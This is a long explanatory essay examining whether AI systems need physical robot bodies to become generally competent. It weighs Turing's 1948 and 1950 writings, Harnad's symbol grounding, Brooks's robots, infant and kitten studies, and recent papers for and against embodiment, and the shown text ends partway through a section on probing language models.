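# Whether AI systems need robot bodies that build equipment and explore the physical world to become generally competent

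## What is the claim, and what counts as general competence?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a computer system that could learn and solve new problems across many fields, as people do. The systems closest to it, language models and their relatives, have no bodies and learn from stored text, images and video, and from practice inside software. Some researchers and engineers expect this kind of learning to reach its limits before it produces general competence. In the strongest version of their view, an AI system cannot become generally competent until it has robots that make their own instruments, cross difficult terrain and explore places such as the deep ocean. The rival view is that a system could become generally competent through computational learning, which means learning from stored data, software environments or simulation, without a robot of its own.

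These two views are exact opposites, but they carry different burdens of proof. The strong claim is that no AI system can become generally competent by learning wholly in computers, so a single system that did so would refute it. The rival view is only that such a system could exist. The failure of any particular model therefore does not refute it, although repeated failures at the same kind of task would make it less believable.

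People often use similar words to defend a milder claim, that robots would help AI systems become generally competent even if they aren't necessary. When Elon Musk posted that Tesla's Optimus robots could one day reach AGI, PYMNTS's *Physical AI May Be the Path to AGI, Experts Say* took the underlying thesis to be that machines acting in the physical world may be on "a more direct path" than software in a data centre, which leaves room for other paths. Showing that robots help would require comparing two systems of similar cost, one with robot experience and one without, and finding the robot-trained system ahead. No robot demonstration can show that robots are necessary, because that would require ruling out every other way to reach general competence.

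Competence also differs from knowledge. A marine biologist is no less competent for not knowing what lives at the bottom of an ocean trench she has never seen, because her competence lies in being able to work out how to look and make sense of what she finds. Much of the deep ocean is unexplored, so there are facts about it that no AI system or person knows. That matters for competence only if exploring the ocean would teach a learner something it could use elsewhere.

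### How these systems learn

The dispute is mostly about training. A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Engineers cut text into short pieces called tokens, mostly words and parts of words. The network takes in a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If it gave the actual next token a probability *p*, its error on that token is −ln *p*, which is about 0.7 when *p* is one half and about 4.6 when *p* is one in a hundred. The training program then shifts the adjustable numbers slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. Nothing in the procedure refers to the world directly. If the model learns anything about fridges or tides, it does so because that improves its predictions of the next token.

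Reinforcement learning trains a system on scores instead of examples. The system tries something, a program or a person scores the result, and training makes high-scoring choices more likely. Developers use it on language models after the text stage, for instance by rewarding code that passes its tests. The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) described the principle in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, writing that a punishment signal should make the events just before it unlikely to recur, and a reward signal should make them more probable. He also saw the method's weakness, which is that a pupil taught only this way cannot receive more information than the total number of rewards and punishments. In modern terms, a pass-or-fail mark carries at most one bit, so a thousand marked attempts give at most a thousand bits, however long each attempt was. Software attempts take few resources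 and can run in huge numbers, but a physical robot needs real time for each attempt and may break something.

A robot policy is the program that turns a robot's sensor readings into movements. Many times a second, it takes in data such as a camera image and the angles of an arm's joints, and outputs the next motor commands. Engineers can train a policy to imitate recordings of people steering the robot, or use reinforcement learning, often in a simulation of the robot. A world model instead predicts what will happen next, often given an action, so that a system can compare possible movements before making any of them.

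The body a system needs to do a job can differ from the body it needs to learn that job. For example, a policy that learned to walk in simulation still needs legs to walk across a field. Much of the argument about AGI and robots conflates these two needs.

### Four claims in one

The strong claim contains at least four others, any of which could be true while the rest are false.

The body claim is that understanding needs a body. On this view, words such as "heavy" and "slippery" cannot mean much to a system that has never lifted anything or lost its footing. If that is right, text alone will never be enough, but a system would still need far less than a robot exploring the seabed. A robot arm bolted to a bench is a body, and a simulated body might also be enough, depending on what a body is supposed to contribute.

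The action claim is about cause and effect. Someone who only watches may see that two things go together without knowing which causes the other, or whether something else causes both. Deliberately changing one of them, which researchers call an intervention, can distinguish these cases. A learner may therefore have to act to learn causes, but the action need not be physical. A program that changes one line of code and reruns the tests has intervened, and has learned how that change affects the software. What it learns this way may not carry over to physical systems such as rivers and engines.

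Another claim, the new-data claim, is that progress needs observations nobody has recorded. The technology writer Kevin Kelly has long argued that thought alone cannot replace experiments. If he is right, somebody has to make new observations, but it need not be the AI system. A human crew on a ship can collect them and send them to a system that never leaves its data centre. Machine learning already relies on second-hand observations recorded by people and their instruments.

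The instrument claim, that a learner must make its own sensors and tools, comes closest to the full picture of robots building equipment in the field. It is also hard to reconcile with how humans become competent. Humanity as a whole made its instruments, but most people have never made one or explored anywhere new, and nobody denies that they have general intelligence. They inherited the results from the few who did, largely through language, and a language model acquires them in a similar way. The instrument claim is therefore more plausible as a claim about what a civilisation needs to keep discovering things than about what a single mind needs to be competent.

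Evidence for one of these claims is therefore only weak evidence for the strong claim. Someone can accept that understanding requires some kind of body, that learning about causes requires some intervention, and that science requires new data, without concluding that an AI system must send out its own robots.

### Turing's roaming machine and his brain without a body

Turing set out the choice between these two ways of developing a machine in a 1948 report, *Intelligent Machinery*, which was not published in his lifetime. *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook* treats the 1950 paper as its successor. Turing suggests in the report that one way to build a thinking machine would be to replace every part of a man with machinery. The roboticist Rodney Brooks quotes the list of parts, which includes television cameras, microphones, loudspeakers, wheels and "handling servo-mechanisms", meaning motorised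 limbs for gripping and moving things. A huge computer would control this body from a distance. Brooks, writing more than sixty years later, found the description fairly close to the research robots then used in dozens of laboratories.

Turing wanted a thinking machine to have a chance of finding things out for itself. He thought it would have to roam the countryside to do so, which would seriously endanger ordinary citizens. He considered this approach probably the sure way to build a thinking machine, but much too slow and impractical. He proposed instead to see what could be done with a brain that had more or less no body and, at most, organs of sight, speech and hearing.

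Turing suggested that a brain without a body could work on games, language learning, translation, cryptography and mathematics. He thought learning languages would be the most impressive of these because it was the most human, but he doubted it was feasible because it seemed to depend too much on sense organs and moving about. Taken literally, that doubt has proved wrong, since language models trained on text write fluent prose in many languages. A defender of Turing could reply that fluency is not understanding. That may be true, but the defender is then claiming that understanding needs a body, which is harder to test than a prediction about what machines can do.

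By 1950 Turing had moved some way from this idea. The last section of his paper from that year proposes writing a program that simulates a child's mind and having a teacher educate it. He says an adult mind comes from its initial state at birth, its education, and "other experience, not to be described as education". Soon after, he divides the problem into two parts, the child program and the education process, and drops the other experience without giving a reason. The machine in the countryside would have collected exactly this kind of experience, which no teacher arranged. One could restate the strong claim as the view that a machine cannot become generally competent without it.

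Alan Turing was not much concerned that a learning machine might lack legs and eyes. He cited Helen Keller, the American writer who lost her sight and hearing in infancy, to show that education can take place as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions. Her case is weaker evidence than he suggested, because she could touch, use her hands and walk, and her teacher taught her by spelling words into her palm. Her education is a good argument against the need for any particular sense, but it is little help in judging whether a pupil with no body could learn.

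Turing's "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" ends with two possible routes to machine intelligence. Researchers might begin with a very abstract activity such as chess, or they might give a machine "the best sense organs that money can buy" and teach it English as one teaches a child, by pointing at things and naming them. Turing did not know which was right and thought both should be tried. Neither route includes the roaming machine he described in 1948. Even the machine with sense organs would see only what its teacher chose. Language models learned English from text, without sense organs or a teacher pointing at things, which is a route Turing did not list.

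### Definitions with physical tasks and without them

Part of the disagreement disappears once the parties say what "general" has to cover, but they often do not. The term AGI was once confined to technical papers and its meaning has since slipped, according to the summary of Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* in Scientific American. Bergmann and Downie (2024) report in *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, an IBM explainer, that academics do not agree on what would qualify as AGI.

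In *AGI Is Not Multimodal*, a 2025 essay in The Gradient, Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral candidate in computer science at Brown University, argues that any complete definition of AGI must at least include problems that originate in physical reality, such as repairing a car, untying a knot and preparing food. He holds that many such problems cannot be turned into the manipulation of symbols. Two people can play Othello with pen and paper, for example, but nobody can sweep a floor that way. A language model with no body does not meet this definition, whatever it knows.

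The definition specifies what a system must be able to do but not where it must learn to do it. If someone trained a knot-untying policy entirely in simulation and loaded it into a robot hand, the robot would pass this part of Spiegel's test, but its success would also count against the strong claim.

Spiegel has a separate argument about learning. He suspects that predicting the next token produces large collections of shallow rules about symbols, because such rules are often easier to learn than a model of the world. He objects to the common remedy of joining networks for text, images and action into one multimodal system. In his view, training each part for its own kind of data leaves the system without coherent concepts, and researchers lack the data on embodied action that a larger version would need. He thinks they should treat embodiment and interaction as primary and let the handling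 of words and images develop from that. This argument supports the body claim and gives some support to the action claim. It does not support the instrument claim, because Spiegel writes nothing about machines that build equipment or explore. He requires that intelligence be situated in "something like a physical world model", and a good simulation could meet that requirement.

Other definitions leave physical tasks out. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, described AGI in July 2026 as a system able to exhibit all the cognitive capacities of the human brain, according to Exame's *Abundância ou catástrofe?* (2026). *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by researchers at his company, is more explicit. It says that physical ability adds to a system's generality but is not a precondition for AGI. It also allows that embodiment might be a way to acquire knowledge that cognitive tasks require.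 If the definition leaves out physical tasks, whether AI needs a body becomes a question about learning, which evidence could answer.

"Cognitive" is not a very clear boundary, though. Much of what a brain does is control movement, and Spiegel maintains that reading, seeing, speaking and moving draw on overlapping cognitive structures. If he is right, a full list of the brain's cognitive capacities might include the knot after all. Bergmann and Downie's definition has the same difficulty, since it requires matching human cognitive abilities "across any task".

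It is also unclear whether humans are a sensible standard. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, take the common definition of AGI as an AI that can do everything a human can do, and question whether humans are truly general. They conclude that the concept is flawed even in its most coherent form. If humans are specialists of a kind, requiring an AI to match them at everything means requiring one particular set of skills, including the manual skills humans happened to evolve. For judging the strong claim, it seems better to define general competence as the ability to learn and solve new problems across many fields. Physical work is one of those fields and should count, but no single physical skill decides whether a system is generally competent.

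### Where the two sides stand

The answer can depend heavily on the definition, as remarks by Google co-founder Sergey Brin in June 2026 show. At AGI House, a gathering place for AI founders in California, someone asked him how world models could help to reach AGI. According to the transcript in Search Engine Journal's *Google's Sergey Brin Sees A Path To AGI But Not Beyond It*, he said he thinks of AGI as an AI that can improve itself. Other people, who he thought were probably more correct, mean an AI that can do anything a person can do. For that, he said, "you absolutely need to be able to understand and interact with the physical world."

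Liang (2026) reported the session under the headline *Google co-founder says AGI's missing piece is the physical world, not language*, which goes further than Brin's own words. Brin called world models key and described them as basically video models. He added that Google had trained its new one, Gemini Omni, on text and everything else in exactly the same way as the rest of the Gemini family. This is computational learning about the physical world. He also guessed that something close to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, could become AGI. Even Brin, who accepts that a system doing everything people do must deal with the physical world, did not propose robots as the way to learn about it.

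Yara (2026), in *谢尔盖·布林现身"开放麦*, a Chinese-language account of the same session, reports that Brin's team does use tools to make tools. His examples, both software, were AI that monitors training runs and AI that generates training data. When someone from heavy industry asked about cars and aircraft, Brin replied that large companies were trying out models on design at the margins, but he was not sure the experiments had fully succeeded. He said that core products that need mechanical engineering were still at the experimental stage.

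Brin and Spiegel disagree on one testable point. Spiegel expects systems that combine text, images and action to end up with inconsistent concepts. Brin told his audience at AGI House that training on one class of problem helps with others. He said that code helps with mathematical reasoning, and image processing with geometry problems posed in text. He gave no figures, and solving a geometry problem is very different from tying a knot, so his examples are at most a hint that such systems' concepts will be more consistent than Spiegel expects.

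Yann LeCun is harder to place. He was chief AI scientist of Meta's research laboratory and is now executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs and a professor at New York University, according to *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). He is among the best-known critics of language models, partly because he calculated how much more data a child takes in through its eyes than a model gets from text. In May 2025 he told an interviewer that nobody will reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs" (transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*). He has also appealed to Moravec's paradox, the observation that what people find intellectually hard can be easy for machines, and vice versa. In The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*, he argues that computers mastered calculus decades ago, while robots still cannot do what any cat can.

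His complaint is about text and scale, and a system that learned from video could in principle address it without a robot, so the complaint does not show that he supports the strong claim. Neither does his use of a cat as the yardstick, since a cat has a body and acts on its surroundings but builds no instruments.

LeCun had used chess to argue that people are poor at tasks they regard as tests of intelligence. Hassabis replied publicly, in an exchange The Decoder also reports, that it is amazing humans could invent chess at all, along with science and the 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. This gives the computational side some support, because it means that general ability can go well beyond the experience that shaped it. But the people who designed the 747 had all grown up handling objects, and they tested their designs in real air. Every generally competent mind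 known so far has had a body, so we cannot tell from the human record alone whether the body was necessary or just always present.

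## Does understanding require a body?

The best-known argument that understanding requires a body is about meaning. A computer handles symbols, and something has to connect those symbols to the things they stand for. Researchers call this connection grounding, and many have doubted that a system could have it without sensing and acting in the world.

### Harnad's dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Stevan Harnad asked how symbols could mean something to the system that uses them, not only to the people who read its output. He was challenging the theory that thinking consists of manipulating symbols by rules. He defined a symbol system as one in which explicit rules combine symbols based only on their shapes, which are arbitrary. People can interpret the whole system as being about horses or the weather, but the rules work the same way without that interpretation.

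Harnad took one illustration from the philosopher John Searle, who in 1980 imagined answering messages in Chinese by following rules for manipulating the characters. Searle could give perfect answers without understanding any Chinese, so a computer following the same rules would not understand it either. Harnad's own illustration is a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Someone trying to learn the language from it would go from one meaningless string of characters to another without finding out what any of them meant. Code-breakers can do something close to this because they already speak a language and know the world the text describes. Harnad thought that learning Chinese this way as a first language would be impossible, and that a purely symbolic mind would face much the same task.

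In practice, people usually connect a program's symbols to what they stand for. Brooks, in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence I, How We Got Here*, gives the example of a program that reasons about cats and mammals. If someone replaced "cat" with "g0537" and "mammal" with "g0083" throughout, the program would draw the same conclusions. Likewise, a person using a search engine chooses words that mean something to her, then decides which results match what she wanted.

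In Harnad's solution, a system would first need iconic representations, his term for internal copies of the patterns that objects cast on its sensors. These would let it compare two horses and judge how alike they are. To recognise something as a horse, it would also need a categorical representation, which keeps only the features that reliably distinguish horses from things it might confuse with them. The word "horse" can then attach to this representation. Once "stripes" has been grounded in the same way, the system can learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes", and could recognise a zebra the first time it saw one.

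This scheme requires less than a robot. Harnad suggests that a neural network could learn the categories from sensory patterns paired with feedback about their names, which is close to how engineers now train programs to label photographs. A camera would supply much of the sensory input he describes. The zebra example also shows that a system needs direct experience for only some of its words, since it can learn the rest from descriptions. Harnad does not say how many words it must learn directly first. He does require more than labelling, because he judges a system by whether it can discriminate, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to, and he lists manipulating objects among the human abilities a theory must explain.

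Harnad's argument doesn't apply exactly to language models, because he held that neural networks are not symbol systems, since their connections do not combine according to a formal syntax. But a model trained only on text still receives nothing except arbitrary tokens, so it faces a form of his dictionary problem, in which words are defined only by other words. Experiments can partly settle how far such a model overcomes this problem.

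Searle's argument also gives only limited support to the claim that understanding requires a body. He considered a version in which the man following the rules controls a robot, and replied that the signals from its cameras would reach the man as more symbols. If that reply is right, adding a body would not produce understanding either. Harnad avoids this result by arguing that sensory representations are not symbols, so his argument better supports the view that sensing matters.

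### Brooks's robots

Harnad proposed a system that joins symbols to sensing. Brooks (1990), in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, wanted to start from the body and expected most of the symbols to become unnecessary. His physical grounding hypothesis is that an intelligent system's representations must be grounded in the physical world, which he thought required sensors and motors rather than typed input and output. The finished system would have to get all its knowledge from physical sensors and express all its goals as physical action. A text-only language model does not meet this standard.

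Brooks based his main argument for starting with movement on the history of life. By his dates, single cells appeared roughly 3.5 billion years ago, the first fish about 550 million years ago and humans in roughly their present form 2.5 million years ago. He dated agriculture to 19,000 years ago and writing to less than 5,000 years ago. On these figures, humans have existed for less than 0.1% of the history of life. Brooks inferred that the hard part of intelligence is moving around in a changing world and sensing it well enough to survive, and that language and reason are "rather simple" once a creature can do that.

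But the order in which abilities evolved is a poor guide to the order in which engineers must build them, because engineers can train a system on human writing and evolution had none to use. Brooks mentions the alternative view that symbols were the key invention and AI researchers could start with them. He rejects it because robots that reasoned with symbols performed worse than physically grounded ones. That was reasonable evidence in 1990 about how to control a robot, but it does not show that a system must learn to move before it can learn language. Language models have since learned to write fluently and to program without learning to move first, the opposite of the order he expected. His defenders can reply that the models learned from the writings of people who had all learned to move before they could write.

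The robot Herbert wandered around offices at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and collected empty soda cans from people's desks, although its behaviour modules sent one another no internal messages. A laser system found a can and turned the robot to face it. The arm's controllers detected that the wheels had stopped and began to search, and the hand closed when something broke an infrared beam between the fingers. Herbert would therefore take a can that someone handed to it, even though it had no plan for that situation. Another robot, Genghis, weighed one kilogram and walked over rough ground on six legs, with no central model of where its legs were. Brooks explained that "the world is its own best model", meaning that a robot that senses often enough doesn't need to keep a description of its surroundings.

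Brooks's robots show how much useful behaviour is possible without reasoning. They are much weaker evidence about what a machine can learn from having a body, because for the most part they did not learn. Brooks and his colleagues designed the layers of behaviour themselves, and he listed automating that work as one of the unsolved problems. Toto, a robot that recognised landmarks and linked them into a map as it moved, is a partial exception. Giving the robots bodies mainly affected the designers, who could not assume that a future vision system would provide their program with a tidy description of the room.

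Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Representation*, abandoned the division between a central reasoner and its senses, and built his "Creatures" from parallel parts that each dealt with the world directly. The cognitive scientist David Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, agreed that a startling amount of intelligent activity needs no reasoning, but argued that a creature can only go so far without concepts. Brooks had already granted that his hypothesis was empirical, and that both his side and the symbolic side were relying on hope that their successes would generalise. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) reports that Brooks recently republished his 2011 case for embodiment, noting that "Embodied AI" is now having its moment.

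### What infants and kittens learn by moving

Developmental psychologists have more direct evidence because they can watch a mind acquire its abilities. In *The Development of Embodied Cognition* (2005), Smith and Gasser define the embodiment hypothesis as the idea that intelligence emerges when an agent interacts with its environment through sensing and moving. They use research on babies to draw six lessons for building intelligent agents.

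One lesson is that input from one sense can help a baby learn from another. When she turns an apple over in her hand, its shading and visible texture change at the same moments as the pressure on her fingers. Because the changes coincide, she can discover regularities she couldn't find through sight or touch alone, without anyone labeling anything for her.

Transparent objects are an exception to one of these regularities. A baby who sees nothing in front of a toy can usually reach straight for it, but a clear wall stops her hand. Smith and Gasser describe babies who had played with transparent containers at home and could then find the opening in a clear box to get a toy out. Babies who had played with opaque containers kept reaching at the wall. By handling clear containers, the first group had learned something that the others had not learned from looking at toys.

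A system might learn that a clear box has solid walls without handling one. A simulated hand in a simulated clear box would also produce a mismatch between sight and touch, and a video of someone else's hand hitting the wall contains some of the same information. Smith and Gasser's conclusion is about a baby grounded in a physical, social and linguistic world, and the kind of intelligence that characterises humans. They make a good case that babies learn this way, but that doesn't show that every generally competent system must.

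In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein tested whether kittens must move themselves to learn to guide their bodies by sight. They raised kittens in the dark and placed them in pairs in a lit carousel, where one kitten could walk around and a mechanism carried the other along with it. Both received equivalent visual stimulation, but only the walker produced it through its own movements. When tested afterward, the walkers put out their paws as they approached a surface and avoided an apparent drop. The passengers failed these tests, but they recovered after being allowed to move about freely in the light.

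Held and Hein's result is strong evidence that kittens need self-produced movement to develop visually guided movement normally. It is much weaker evidence that understanding requires a body, because the passenger kittens had bodies but lacked control over what they saw. Engineers can give a program that control by letting it steer a simulated camera, so that each command changes its next image. The passengers' recovery also means that they had missed some necessary practice but could still learn from it later. The experiment did not test general competence. It tested paw placement and responses to drops, which could not show whether a kitten that misjudged a drop could still learn where its food was.

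Hein later reported that kittens cannot develop visually guided reaching until they can use sight to guide walking. He also suggested that eye movements might constrain the development of all visually coordinated movement. Both claims concern how one movement skill depends on another, and they fall far short of showing that reasoning or language depends on such skills.

### People born without sight or without arms

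Human disabilities provide a better test of whether knowledge depends on particular experiences. People blind from birth, for instance, know a good deal about colour and light, although their knowledge has revealing gaps. If understanding colour required seeing it, they should know very little about it.

Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny (2019) compared what sighted people and people born blind knew about the appearance of animals. The groups agreed substantially about size, shape and skin texture, but much less about colour. Sighted people find an animal's colour easier to put into words than its shape or texture, so if blind people memorised descriptions, colour should have been among the easiest things for them to learn. The researchers concluded that blind participants inferred much of what they knew from the kind of animal and where it lives. Someone who knows that a bat is a mammal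 can infer that it has fur, but can't easily infer whether the fur is brown or grey.

This result partly supports both sides. It shows that a person can acquire structured knowledge about appearances without sight, partly by reasoning, but that some facts are hard to recover this way, even when other people could easily state them. Still, nobody would conclude from such a gap that a blind person lacks general competence.

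Understanding an action evidently does not require having the limb that performs it. Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza found that people born with no arms, or with severely shortened ones, were on the whole as good at recognising and predicting hand actions as people with typical arms. This conflicts with some theories of perception, which hold that we understand other people's hand actions by silently rehearsing the movement in our own motor system. If those theories were right, people who have never had hands should find hand actions harder to recognise and predict.

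A supporter of the body claim can reasonably reply that the people in both studies have bodies. Blind people can touch and hear things, and walk among them. People born without arms can see hands, and many use their feet to handle objects. The studies show that a person can do without one source of experience when others remain, but they don't show that a learner could do without them all. The same objection applies to Turing's appeal to Helen Keller.

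However, the studies undermine a simple version of the body claim, in which each concept gets its meaning from the matching bodily experience. People can often get what that experience contributes in other ways, including from language. Supporters of the body claim now have to explain what the remaining senses provide that recorded images and sounds could not.

### From every known mind to every possible mind

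In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a paper from an August 2025 workshop on neuroscience and AI, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) hypothesise that embodiment is necessary for general intelligence, though not necessarily sufficient. They point out that the only agents everyone agrees are intelligent have bodies, and that the complex behaviour of animals such as octopuses, dolphins and chimpanzees is evolutionarily continuous with that of humans.

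Evidence from other animals doesn't make the inference from humans much stronger, because all animals, including humans, came from the same evolutionary process, which selected for bodies that survived and reproduced. They all need oxygen too, but we don't conclude from this that a generally intelligent computer would have to breathe. To test whether bodies are necessary, we would need either a mind without one or a convincing account of what a body contributes.

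Fellous and colleagues think that an agent which explores a complex environment, changes it and is changed by it will gain the experience to understand that environment interactively. They also expect the environment to supply meaningful rewards and punishments. This is plausible, but they say only that embodiment could give neural models "a natural path" to such abilities, which does not rule out other paths.

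They also define embodiment broadly. An embodied system may be physical, biological or simulated, as long as it senses and acts on an environment and has a body subject to the physics of its world. A simulated animal in a simulated field would qualify, so the hypothesis could be true even if the strong claim about robots is false. Their description of intelligence is also broad. They describe it as adaptive behaviour that lets an organism learn, survive and reproduce, which makes bodies look necessary almost by definition.

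Their most troublesome suggestion is that embodiment may turn "simulated" general intelligence, which they say language models may already be showing, into "actual" general intelligence. If a system with no body matched people on every task we could give it, someone could still call its intelligence simulated. Without a test that distinguishes the two, no success by a bodiless system could count against the hypothesis.

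Tan and Jaiswal (2023) give more specific arguments in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, a position paper for a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. They first argue that people want general-purpose robots, and that an AI controlling a robot has to understand the robot's body and surroundings. They admit that someone could call this robotics and leave it out of AGI, but reply that even abstract planning depends on physical limits, since a route isn't feasible if the ceiling is too low or the floor too weak. This shows that a planner needs information about ceilings and floors, but not that it has to get that information through its own physical experience.

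They also argue that language gives only an interpretation of reality. For example, "a room with toys on the floor" suggests a mess, but how messy the room is depends on degree and judgement, and a full description would be too long to use. This is a good argument against learning from text alone, but it has less force against a system that also learns from video, which shows where the toys are without a judgement about whether they are a mess.

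Another of their examples is someone asking whether a banana is ripe enough to eat. They say that any explanation must ultimately rest on other people having eaten bananas of a similar shade without harm. But whoever answers can rely on that experience second-hand, just as most people know not to eat death cap mushrooms because others have been poisoned by them.

Tan and Jaiswal's main argument is about proof. No accepted test for AGI exists, so recognising it would depend on the judgement of informed people. They predict that most discerning AI researchers would not be fully convinced until an AI had successfully controlled a robot in live, uncontrolled conditions for a long time. This would be a demanding test, because the real world is unpredictable and never repeats itself exactly. But passing it, like passing Spiegel's knot test, would not show where the system learned its skills, and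 their definition of embodiment allows a virtual environment. They also cite the poor common sense of 2023 language models, which is evidence only about those models.

### Grounding without embodiment

Marcus Ma and Shrikanth Narayanan argue in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) that intelligence needs grounding but does not need a body. They define grounding as giving symbols consistent, causal values based on things that exist outside the symbols, and embodiment as being present in physical space. They define an agent as anything that senses and acts in an environment in a continuous loop, and the environment may be digital.

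One paper defines intelligence by four traits, chosen by examining five established definitions. It argues that an agent with all four traits is intelligent and that none of them requires a body, so intelligence does not require one. It also concludes that intelligence requires grounding, because three of the traits do.

| Trait | What it requires, according to Ma and Narayanan | Their evidence that a body is unnecessary |
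|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Grounded values that rank some states as better than others | Survival is only one difficult goal, and a digital environment could set others |
| Prediction | Patterns in data, without grounding | Language models predict text very well |
| Understanding causes | Acting in a consistent environment and observing the results | Language models improve when they can use software tools |
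| Learning from experience | Grounded values and a method for reaching better states | Programs learned chess and Go by trial and error |

The first row concerns a common biological argument, that intelligence grows out of an organism's need to keep itself alive. Ma and Narayanan reply that staying alive requires intelligence because it is a long and difficult goal in a changing environment. They think a sufficiently complex set of goals in a sufficiently complex digital environment could also require intelligence.

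They then imagine such an agent as a language model on a server that can browse the internet, keep files as its memory and write its own software tools. A cooperative human sets its goals, answers its questions and carries out its instructions, but contributes no ideas. Asked to make a set amount of money by a deadline, the agent might sell code fixes or small programs, compare what each earns and expand whatever earns the most. The human would handle money transfers and websites that block bots. Ma and Narayanan contend that an optimal version could complete arbitrarily complex tasks on a par with the human.

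The idea of using software as an environment goes back at least to the argument with Brooks. In *Intelligence without Robots*, Etzioni (1993) proposed "softbots" (software robots) that would work in operating systems and databases. He considered these real environments, with problems such as planning on incomplete information, and expected experiments in them to be cheaper and to avoid many difficulties peripheral to AI research. He concluded that robotics was neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for that research. His claim was about how to study AI, so it is more modest than Ma and Narayanan's.

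The thought experiment illustrates Ma and Narayanan's position but cannot prove it, because it assumes, with the words "if implemented optimally", that this kind of agent could become generally competent, which is what the two sides dispute. The human is also a problem, because an agent that can tell a person to do things has the use of a body, even if it thinks of every step itself. Ma and Narayanan could remove the human and still have an agent that earns money online, but it could no longer do whatever the human can do.

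Their definition of intelligence may also be too easy to satisfy. A Go program has a goal, predicts how a game will develop, learns the effects of its moves and improves with experience. It appears to have all four traits within Go, but it can't do anything else. The argument therefore shows at most that a bodiless agent could be intelligent in some environment. General competence requires the traits to work across many fields, and the examples in the table come from several systems, most of them narrow.

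Some of the apparent disagreement with Fellous and colleagues is about what "embodiment" means. Ma and Narayanan count only physical presence, while Fellous and colleagues also count simulated bodies. An agent that learned everything in a physics simulator would therefore be embodied only under the second definition. The two views differ more substantively over the internet agent, which senses and acts but has no body, physical or simulated.

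Ma and Narayanan also consider the objection that digital environments carry too little information. They cite the sampling theorem, under which a signal whose highest frequency is *f* can be reconstructed exactly from more than 2*f* samples per second. For sounds up to 20,000 cycles per second, that means a little over 40,000 samples per second. So storing signals as separate numbers is not a barrier in itself. But the theorem applies to signals that somebody has recorded, so it does not help with the weight of a stone that nobody has lifted or put on a scale.

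The paper has the most difficulty dismissing the objection that physical intuition, the everyday sense of how objects move and behave, requires a body. It first replies that an intelligent agent may not need physical intuition, since an agent in a digital environment only has to master that environment. This reply fails if general competence includes physical work. The paper also replies that a system could learn physical intuition from images and sound, and cites programs that learned about gravity from visual data alone. But it concedes that this would be extremely inefficient, that embodied experience may be the only tractable way to model physical intuition, and that artificial intelligence will probably arise first from embodied systems. The paper therefore defends learning without a body as possible in principle, but concedes many of the practical points that would matter to an engineer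 with a limited budget.

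## How much of the physical world can be learned from text, images and video?

Ma and Narayanan conceded that a system would learn physical intuition from recordings very inefficiently. Trained models now provide some evidence of how far such learning can go. Text is the hardest case, because it describes sights, sounds and forces but doesn't contain them.

### What predicting text requires

Training rewards a language model only for giving a high probability to the next token, but some texts are hard to predict without keeping track of what they describe. For example, a text might describe a walk through a grid of streets, one block at a time, and end by stating where the walker is relative to the start. With four possible directions at each block, there are 4²⁰ twenty-block walks, or about a trillion. A model could not memorise them all, but it could predict every ending by keeping two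 running totals, one for net blocks north and one for net blocks east. Those totals represent the walker's position, although nobody designed the model to track it.

A language model's average error in predicting the next token is H(*p*) + D(*p*‖*q*), where *p* is the true distribution of next tokens in some context and *q* is the model's. H(*p*) is the unpredictability of the text, which no model can remove. D(*p*‖*q*) is the extra error from wrong probabilities, and it is zero only when *q* equals *p*. If the next word depends on whether a glass has fallen off a table, a model that fails to track the glass will have the wrong probabilities and a higher error.

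Training may still fail to produce such a representation. Spiegel, who suspects that models learn shallow rules about symbols, notes in The Gradient that supporters of the opposite theory cite benchmark scores and the fact that large models tend to develop similar internal representations. The scores are weak evidence for that theory, because a large enough collection of shallow rules could also produce them.

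Calling a model "just a next-token predictor" doesn't settle the question either, because the task that shaped a system need not describe everything the system has learned to do. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) argue in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* that people who dismiss models this way need to justify the dismissal further. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares a model's training with evolution, which shaped the human genome for survival and reproduction, and adds that human brains also predict their next sense data.

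The information missing from text sets a firmer limit. Let *W* be the state of the world, *T* a body of text about it and *M* a model trained only on that text. By information theory, I(*W*; *M*) ≤ I(*W*; *T*), where I measures how much one thing reveals about another, so the model cannot contain more information about the world than the text does. According to The Decoder, a team from Meta and New York University calls text a lossy compression of reality, meaning that it discards detail. But eyes and cameras discard detail too, and text includes measurements people have made with telescopes, scales and microscopes. For some facts, such as the mass of an electron, people can learn more by reading than by looking around.

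### Looking for the world inside a model

Researchers can look for these representations with a probe, a small program trained to read a particular fact from a model's internal numbers. As a language model processes a word such as "Lima", each layer produces a long list of numbers, *h*. A linear probe estimates the city's latitude and longitude as *Ah* + *b*. The researchers adjust *A* and *b* until the estimates are about right for some cities, then test the probe on cities they left out. If it works on those too, the model's numbers contain the locations in a form that simple arithmetic can extract.

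Several early tests examined what language models trained only on text had learned about colour and space. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found that the way models arranged colour words partly matched how similar people perceive the colours to be. In 2022 Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave models a few examples linking words to colours or directions, and the largest models could extend the pattern to words outside the examples. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark used linear probes to read the locations of places and the dates of events from Llama 2.

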